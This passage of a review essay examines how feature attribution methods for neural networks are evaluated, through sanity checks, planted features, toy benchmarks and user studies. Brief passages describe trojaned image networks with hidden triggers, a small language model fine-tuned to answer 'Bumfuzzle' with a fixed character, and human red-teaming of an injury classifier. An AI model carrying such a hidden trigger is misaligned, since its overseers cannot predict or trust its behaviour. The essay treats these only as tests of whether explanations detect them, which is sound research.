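Another problem is that the similarity measure favours noisy maps. Suppose the maps before and after scrambling the weights have a correlation of 0.5. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, lowers the correlation to 0.25. The method then seems more sensitive to the weights, even though the noise contains no information about them. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images are. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

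They also replaced highly ranked regions with blurred copies, and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods on this test. This evidence is weaker, because Song and colleagues found that removal tests favour smooth maps, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to pass or fail a method, not to rank the methods that pass.

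Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their Smooth version scrambles the network from the input end and averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made the gradient methods look much less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also changes the method being tested, since it turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad.

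Their Efficient version scrambles the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map rises. Entropy is higher when the scores are spread over many different values. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. However, this entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score, not on where they are, so it would not change if scrambling moved a highlight from the dog to the lawn without changing its size or strength.

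### Planting a feature

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it highlights the right things. To test that, researchers can add a feature to the data and check whether the map highlights it. However, it is hard to make sure that the network uses the feature. If a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, a network could learn to recognise the stamp, but it could also use the medical signs and ignore the stamp.

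In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned new labels to photographs of birds, so nothing in the original photographs could predict the label. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network can do well on this task only by using the alteration. With 200 test photographs, the probability of reaching 95 per cent accuracy by luck is below $10^{-40}$.

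Earlier tests had no such guarantee. In one, dogs and birds always had different backgrounds, and the designers expected a correct map to highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also do well from the animals alone.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermarks. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they measured what share of each map's total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the region where the alteration could appear. The share should have been close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, averaging 69 per cent, but the regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so random scores would have averaged 40 per cent.

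The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence, even though a network can use either as evidence. SHAP also assigned more importance to watermarks in larger type, but users need more help noticing small watermarks, because they can see large ones on their own.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do by using those words. Yet those words received 8.6 per cent of its attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of all the words. This is good evidence against reading attention weights as attributions. The attention layer could still have used information from the articles, because an earlier layer had already mixed information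 from each word into its neighbours.

In 2023 Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods from a public software library on trojaned networks, which are trained to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern (the trigger) appears in the image. They measured the average difference between each method's map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, a fairly simple method published by Zeiler and Fergus in 2013, consistently beat a blank map of all zeros.

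A map can have a larger average error than a blank map and still show the trigger clearly. Suppose a trigger covers 2 per cent of a photograph, and a map gives 1 to every pixel of the trigger and 0.03 to every other pixel. Anyone looking at the map would see the trigger at once, but its average error is 0.029, while a blank map's is 0.02. The measure used by Zhou and colleagues would also give the map only 40 per cent, because the faint scores add up over so many pixels. Casper similarly pointed out that a map can be informative without matching the trigger exactly. He added that a blank map is still a weak baseline, since a map could beat it by highlighting one pixel of the trigger and nothing else. These results show that the maps don't closely match the trigger, but only studies with people can show whether users would miss it.

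### Building the model by hand

Planting a feature ensures that the network uses it but does not determine how. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small networks by hand in *XAI-Units*, so that each network has a single known behaviour.

One of their tests has inputs that cancel each other. A normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Let $x$ be 1 for a normal temperature and $c$ be 1 if the patient has taken the drug. A simplified network for how far the temperature counts towards "low risk" is

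$$f(x,c)=\text{ReLU}(x-2c)$$

For a patient with a normal temperature who has taken the drug, $f(1,1)=0$. The benchmark defines the true attributions by setting the inputs to a reference of zero one at a time, starting with the drug:

$$\phi_c=f(1,1)-f(1,0)=-1,\qquad \phi_x=f(1,0)-f(0,0)=1$$

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all assign 0 to both inputs, because the ReLU is off at the input and along the whole path from the reference. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the temperature and −1/2 for the drug, which is closer to the right answer. The full benchmark had a similar result, with a mean squared error of 0.175 for each of the three gradient-based methods and 0.055 for Shapley values estimated by sampling.

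The result depends on the order of removal. Removing the temperature first gives $f(1,1)-f(0,1)=0$ for the temperature and $f(0,1)-f(0,0)=0$ for the drug, so both true attributions become 0:

| Method | Scores for temperature and drug | Error if the drug is removed first | Error if the temperature is removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
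| Shapley value | (1/2, −1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Another test in the benchmark uses the opposite order. In this test, the weight of one input, such as salary, depends on a second input, such as whether the client is old or young. The benchmark removes salary first. Age then can't affect the output, so its true attribution is always 0. The three gradient-based methods had no error on this test, and the sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073.

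The "true" attribution also depends on the reference input. Lee and colleagues include a test for inputs whose zero value is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, and write that a method should ideally give such an input a non-zero score. But their formula measures the effect of changing each input to its reference value, which is also 0, so nothing changes and the "true" attribution is 0. The formula would give the heart rate a non-zero score only if the reference were a normal heart rate.

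Some known answers don't depend on these choices. If an input never affects a prediction, an explanation of what the model uses should give it a score of 0. Lee and colleagues built a classifier with such inputs and found that DeepLIFT, as implemented in the software library Captum, gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. The library was applying a normalisation step to the wrong layer, and the error fell to 0 when they followed the original DeepLIFT paper's recommendation. Researchers comparing methods on photographs could easily have mistaken this software bug for a weakness of DeepLIFT.

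### Taking parts off artificial birds

Hand-built networks are too simple to classify realistic images. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead controlled the images and trained ordinary networks on them. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render the same scene again without the beak, so they don't need a fill value. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a picture of a bird without a beak isn't out of distribution for the networks.

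The true importance of a part is how far the class score falls when that part is missing. Hesse and colleagues ranked the parts by true importance and compared that ranking with the one given by each explanation. All 24 combinations of network and explanation method they tested did poorly on this measure. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably identify which mattered most.

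This known answer also depends on how importance is defined. Here it is measured by removing one part at a time, which is occlusion. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one changes little, so both get a true importance near 0, as the two ears did. A method that divides the importance between them would be marked wrong. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. BagNet, which got the highest overall score, comes close to meeting that assumption because it classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

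### Do results on toys carry over to real networks?

The main objection to these tests is that nobody needs explanations of toy examples. Lee and colleagues concede that a method's results on hand-built networks may not hold for real ones, and Hesse and colleagues say the same of their birds, which they compare to a controlled laboratory experiment. Success on a toy example is therefore weak evidence for a method. For example, nearly every method in XAI-Units was almost exactly right on a linear model, which was predictable from proofs that many of them do the same calculation on linear models.

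Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method is supposed to work on any network, a wrong answer on one simple network refutes that claim. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that their dataset remains useful as long as methods struggle to explain networks trained on it.

A toy network can also exaggerate a method's weakness. On the test with cancelling inputs, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network but only 0.060 for networks trained on the same task. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict between the inputs over many neurons, so one inactive neuron no longer blocks the whole gradient.

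Their test on language models shows how a toy model can make a method look better than it is. They trained two versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions did so every time. Feature ablation, which removes one word at a time, scored a perfect 1.000 for attributing the reply to that word in one version, but only 0.078 in the other. The higher score came from the version trained more aggressively, which was less like a model people would use because it solved only 8 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50 per cent for the original model.

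When nobody knows the correct scores, as with ordinary data, researchers can still check explanations for consistency. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, set out rules that explanations should follow. For example, shifting the highest-ranked feature should change the prediction more than shifting the lowest-ranked one by the same amount. On models of Californian house prices, SHAP and LIME each broke this rule for 6 per cent of inputs. On models of wine quality, SHAP broke it for 26 per cent and LIME for 20 per cent.

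Spieker and colleagues caution that an explanation can break a rule without being wrong. Suppose $f=3x_1+x_2$, the two features are independent and each averages 0, and the input is $(0.1,\,2)$. The correct SHAP scores are 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first, but shifting $x_1$ changes the prediction three times as much as shifting $x_2$ by the same amount.

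## Do higher scores mean the explanation is more useful?

New attribution methods often beat older ones by small margins. *ConEx* (2026), which builds saliency maps from concepts, scored 59.62 on insertion and 8.03 on deletion (where lower is better) for a network that classifies bird photographs, compared with 58.81 and 8.96 for the best older method. But a method can gain a point on a score without helping with any of the tasks people use saliency maps for, such as predicting what a network will do, catching its mistakes or finding out whether it relies on the wrong evidence.

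### When the scores can't answer the question

Mathematical proof alone rules out some uses of explanation methods. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the reference) and linear (adding two models adds their scores).

Suppose a user sees the score of one feature and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as "Would a small increase in this feature raise the output?" The user's sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct. The specificity is the lowest probability of answering "no" among all the models for which "no" is correct. Someone who ignores the score and says "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$.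 The theorem shows that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no way of reading the scores does better:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Two models with a single input show why:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-4\,\text{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at the reference $x'=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. A user who sees only the score has to make the same prediction for both models, so any rule for predicting whether the output will rise or fall that is right about $f$ with probability $p$ is right about $g$ with probability $1-p$.

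The same thing can happen with many features. We can add to any model a function of feature $j$ alone that is 0 near the current input and $-c$ at the reference. The new scores are the old ones plus the scores of the added function, by linearity. The added function's scores sum to $c$, by completeness, and Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to feature $j$ because no other feature affects that function. The score of feature $j$ therefore rises by $c$, which can be any number, although the model behaves as before near the input. SHAP measures from the average output, so for SHAP the added function has to average $-c$ over the data instead.

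Neural networks count as rich enough because they can include such a function by using a few extra neurons. Linear models are not rich enough, and their score for feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, so you can work out the direction of the slope from the score whenever the feature differs from its reference.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $g$. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and would give the correct slopes of 1 and −1 here. But some benchmarks give complete methods higher scores, and this example shows that a method can be complete and still give the user no information about how the output changes with the input.

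Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question the user needs answered, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the example, running the model at 1 and 1.1 is enough. This gets harder when the question involves many features at once, or when the user doesn't know which feature to change.

### Do more accurate heatmaps help people predict a model?

We can't work out from theory how much people learn from a heatmap. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured this by varying the heatmaps' accuracy. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. Each person saw heatmaps that overlapped the correct stretch by 100,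 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate heatmaps helped, but not at every level. Raising heatmap accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people reached an accuracy of 80 per cent, and many of the others stayed near chance. People still had to work out what the AI was detecting, because a heatmap only showed them where to look.

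The effect of a very small improvement would be hard to detect in a study like this. Baer and colleagues chose groups of about 50 people to reliably detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. Under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of one point would take about 3,700 people per group.

The study used no real network or attribution method, and overlap with a known region isn't the same as a deletion score. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

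Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested real attribution methods on real networks with 1,150 participants. Participants saw photographs with a network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without maps. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table summarizes accuracy relative to people who never saw a map, whose score is 1. Bold marks statistically significant improvements.

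| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| A map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

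By the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the network's output 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without maps. But no method helped with the foxes, and gradient saliency, which was among the best methods for leaves, was among the least useful for huskies.

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. The study had only six methods, and only two tasks on which any of them helped, so it is weak evidence that improving the score makes maps worse. It is better evidence that researchers can't use the deletion score in place of a test with people.

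They suggest that attribution methods failed on the foxes because the maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that a network uses the snow is enough to predict how it will tell huskies from wolves, but knowing that it uses a fox's ears doesn't reveal which ear shape it associates with each species. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

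People can use the same kind of test for written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that an observer can predict a language model's answer to a related question more accurately after reading the model's explanation of its first answer.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Predicting a model's output is different from knowing when to trust it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations. Without explanations, they were fairly good at relying on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

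*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists four other studies in which explanations may have raised users' accuracy, including one by Bansal and colleagues. However, higher accuracy doesn't always mean that people understood the explanations. Suppose an AI answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person accepts 70 per cent of its answers at random. The person will be right 62 per cent of the time. If an explanation persuades the person to accept 90 per cent of the answers, still at random, accuracy rises to 74 per cent, although the person is no better at spotting mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy in their study by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

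*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use four kinds of visual explanation to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. When people saw Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. In another task, people saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

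Kim and colleagues attribute people's frequent belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But they had no group without explanations, so people may simply tend to believe predictions. Prototype networks classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hides information these networks use to classify and asks for overly fine-grained ratings. These two objections don't affect the multiple-choice results for Grad-CAM.

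### Finding a problem nobody has named

Explanations would be especially valuable if they could reveal a problem the user wasn't looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and only some knew about the possible false cues.

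The study compared SmoothGrad with two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chose, such as stripes. Influence functions find the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median recommendations.

| Explanation | Normal network, cues not mentioned | Network using a false cue, cues not mentioned | Network using a false cue, cues mentioned |
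|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked unless people knew what to look for, and that even then only TCAV led them to reject the faulty network. Rejection is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it understates the explanations' effect. Among people who didn't know what to look for, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median recommendation for the faulty network from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the normal one. The explanations may have made people more doubtful without giving them enough evidence to reject the network.

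They also compared the maps directly, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the maps mostly highlighted it. But all four attribution methods also tended to highlight the tag for a network that didn't use it, so a map could wrongly suggest that the network used the tag.

On X-rays without the tag, the maps from the normal and faulty networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The paper takes this as evidence that the maps wouldn't warn a user about the tag, although on its own scale these values mean the maps look quite different. The difference alone wouldn't tell a user much, because two ordinary networks might also produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without false cues, and argues that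 some methods may be able to detect unknown false cues.

The evidence is more encouraging when people can test their ideas on the model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired people to write passages in which someone was hurt but a classifier meant to detect injuries in stories missed the injury. A tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The tool cut the average time to find a mistake from 20 minutes to 13, and from 44 minutes to 26 on a version of the classifier already trained on such mistakes.

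This is a benefit on a practical task, and it is much larger than a one-point gain on a deletion score. However, people used the highlights and suggestions together, so we can't tell from the study how much the highlights helped. The suggestions may account for most of the improvement, since the tool had already tested them on the classifier.

### Why people can feel helped when they aren't

People's ratings are a poor measure of how much an explanation has helped them. In the study with the curves, 40 per cent of people in the group with 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent in the group with 55 per cent overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though they predicted its answers barely better than chance. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, but at most 0.24 with accuracy. The ratings seem to have measured people's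 general impression of the explanation more than how well they could use it.

This is probably because people can see whether a map looks sensible but not whether it matches the model's calculation. Without feedback, they may never find out that it misled them. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of each method from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 once people saw how well they had done. Even so, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

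Self-reports and measured results can also agree. Without the tool, the people looking for mistakes in the injury classifier were slower and found the work much more frustrating. They could see the classifier's score change as they edited the text, so they had immediate evidence of whether the tool was helping.

A person can also benefit from an explanation in a way that a particular test doesn't measure. For example, an engineer might get ideas for further tests from a saliency map and be right to call it helpful, even if it doesn't improve predictions. But a high rating doesn't show which of two maps gave better ideas, or whether the engineer would have had the same ideas without either.

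### Comparing explanations with something simpler

A test with people can also compare an attribution method with a much simpler kind of help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Their decisions reliably improved when they were shown any of three aids: similar examples, LIME heatmaps, or heatmaps that highlighted random words. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so an improvement with LIME is evidence that its scores were useful only if it is larger than the improvement with random highlights.

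In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made several such comparisons on photographs. They asked 320 people to decide whether a network's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the prediction. Others saw a heatmap from a separate network that finds the main object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. Some of the test photographs were ordinary, and others were altered to fool the network.

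| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. The three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly, so there was no sign that heatmaps based on the classifier were more useful than one that ignored it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone, probably because the breeds were hard for non-experts to tell apart.

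The results also depend on the choice of test images. Nguyen and colleagues included equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and altered photographs. When they left out the altered ones and weighted the rest to match the original datasets, heatmaps raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.79 per cent with confidence alone to as much as 88.77 per cent. In the same analysis, showing people similar photographs gave the best result on dog breeds, 82.88 per cent, slightly above the 81.14 per cent that the network's confidence score achieved without a person. Heatmaps can therefore help with ordinary photographs, but a user may do better with similar examples, which don't require an attribution method.

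They also checked whether three automatic scores for how well a heatmap matches the object's location, including the Pointing Game, predicted people's accuracy. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues similarly found almost no relationship between such scores and how much people trusted a prediction. A better score for matching an object's location is therefore little evidence that a heatmap will help someone judge a prediction.

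For some tasks, the simplest alternative is to let people change the input and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Ziegler and colleagues' tool already does this when it ranks replacement words by their effect on the classifier. A study could test whether the attribution highlights make people faster by giving one group only the suggested words and another group both the words and the highlights.

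## Why does the field keep producing small variations?

Neither automatic scores nor studies with people have identified a single best attribution method, and researchers keep adding new ones. The reasons they give for this are based on anything from counts of published papers to guesses about what reviewers like, so some deserve more confidence than others.

### What explanation papers contain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanation research should work on its foundations before adding more methods. To see what researchers publish, they searched abstracts from three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the papers mainly about explaining models, which left 617 papers from six conferences between 2023 and 2025. The model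 answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it claimed to contain a formal definition of interpretability. The questions covered what the papers claimed, not whether the claims were right. A smaller check covered CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method is the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
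| Comparison with existing methods | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A new evaluation score | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| A formal definition of the goal | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| A study with users | 11% | 19% | 20% |

To check the labels, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88 per cent). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. The check also covered only about one paper per question, too few to measure the model's accuracy on any one question.

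Even if the model had wrongly counted 12 per cent of all the papers as proposing new methods, the true share would still be 65 per cent, compared with the reported 77 per cent. Errors matter more for the two figures of 11 per cent. A model that wrongly marked one paper in nine as containing a formal definition would produce a figure of 11 per cent even if no paper contained one.

Other surveys differ widely on how many papers include studies with users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed more than 300 conference papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in five evaluated it with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found only 128 such studies among 18,254 papers, or 0.7 per cent. But they read only papers whose title or abstract contained a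 phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and their search terms didn't include "user study". So their figure is almost certainly too low, and a share between 10 and 20 per cent is more believable.

The 77 per cent figure is also weaker evidence about attribution methods than it might seem, because only 18 per cent of the papers were mainly about attribution, and about half studied models designed to be interpretable from the start. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't measure how similar the new methods were to old ones or compare explanation research with the rest of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common. Their survey is good evidence that explanation research concentrates on methods, but the evidence that many of those methods are small variations comes from comparing their formulas.

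### How users choose a method

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, about two thirds of them in academia. Their main results exclude nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design, leaving 34. Attribution methods were the most popular kind of explanation, but the 24 mentions covered 16 different methods.

Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method. Of the 34, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 said rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. If users choose this way, a better method won't necessarily replace a worse one, and a mediocre variant can stay in use if it has good software.

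This evidence is suggestive and comes from a small group of volunteers. If popularity mattered as much as people said, their choices should have clustered on a few methods, but each method was mentioned 1.5 times on average. People may have meant popular within their own specialism, or they may have had different tasks, which Moshkovitz and colleagues accept as a legitimate reason for some of the spread.

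### Why a variant is easy to justify

A method is hard to reject if nobody has said what it should find. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blame an "algorithm-first paradigm", in which researchers build a method before defining the problem. They point out that Ribeiro and colleagues never specified which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition.

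One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows the consequence. Suppose a disease and age both raise blood pressure, but the disease is equally common at every age. A model can detect the disease by subtracting the effect of age, $f = x_{\text{pressure}} - x_{\text{age}}$. If a patient's blood pressure is 3 units above normal and age accounts for 2 of those units, the model outputs 1. Gradient times input gives blood pressure a score of 3 and age a score of −2.

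Haufe and colleagues consider a score like the one for age misleading, because age alone carries no information about the disease. But the model subtracts age, so anyone asking what the model computes would want age to have a score. One researcher could propose a method that gives age a score, another could propose one that doesn't, and both could claim to have corrected a mistake.

The survey documents that formal definitions are rare. The claim that this causes the variants is an inference, and some evidence goes against it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both come with axioms, yet each has many variants because the axioms leave open choices such as the reference input. To stop the variants, a definition would also have to specify those choices.

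Many of these choices are numbers that a researcher can adjust. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of LIME's neighbourhood, since nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation it should control. In the ear example, changing that one number moved each ear's score from 1/2 to almost 0. When the user's question doesn't determine the number, researchers can pick whichever value gives the best results and present it as an improvement. Nine of the 34 people surveyed said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters, but the survey didn't measure how much researchers tune their own methods compared with the ones they want to beat.

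The best-supported cause is the lack of a trusted score for eliminating weaker methods. Earlier comparisons showed that common scores rank the same methods in different orders. There are also many scores to choose from: *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic scores for explanations, and could only reduce those scores to 41 groups.

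With so many scores, nearly any method can come first on at least one. Suppose 17 methods are equally good and 20 unrelated scores rank them at random. Each method then has a 70 per cent chance of coming first on at least one score. Real scores overlap, which lowers the chance, but researchers can also design a new score to suit their method. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that benchmarks of this kind turn into "advertisement space". They deliberately name no offending papers, so their complaint is informed testimony, not a measurement. About three quarters of the papers in the conference survey did compare their methods with existing ones, but the field has too few comparisons that other researchers would accept as decisive.

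Heatmaps make variants easier to justify because readers can see a difference at once. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few example explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that authors can cherry-pick such examples.

Smoothing a map, sharpening it or merging it with another nearly always changes how it looks, so a researcher who makes a variant can nearly always show a new picture. This probably encourages variants, but the surveys didn't test that. Researchers may also rely less on pictures alone than they once did, since more than half of the recent conference papers claimed to test faithfulness. But the two surveys classified papers differently, so they can't establish a trend.

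### Why a variant is worth publishing

Variants are easy to make. The main change from Grad-CAM to XGrad-CAM is five lines of code, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new removal methods for a single paper. A study with users is harder because it needs participants, money and time. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this is why machine learning researchers avoid such studies, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

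Peer review may also favour variants. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, write that it "places a premium on technical novelty". They suspect that the field outgrew its supply of experienced reviewers, and that newer reviewers are more likely to demand a novel design or be impressed by an irrelevant theorem. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him, early in his doctorate, to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth.

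Such habits could explain why papers like Grad-CAM++ present a small change to a formula with a long derivation. But Lipton and Steinhardt present their account of the causes as speculation, and they were writing about machine learning as a whole. The conference survey can't confirm their account, because it covers only accepted papers. If 77 per cent of accepted papers propose new methods, reviewers may prefer such papers, or researchers may submit more of them. Comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of paper would help to separate these explanations.

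The imbalance may start before review. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop to showcase practical uses of explanations. Few of the submissions were about applications, even though the organisers had asked for them. One workshop is weak evidence, and researchers with strong applied results may have sent them to medical or engineering journals instead.

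### Progress that shrank under equal tuning

Other parts of machine learning also have weak comparisons and pressure to publish. Researchers there have rerun published methods under fairer conditions and measured how much of the reported progress remained.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which lets a computer search for similar images. Many papers had reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim trained old and new methods with the same network and chose the settings for each with the same automatic search. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss scored 26.53 out of 100 and the best newer method 26.70.

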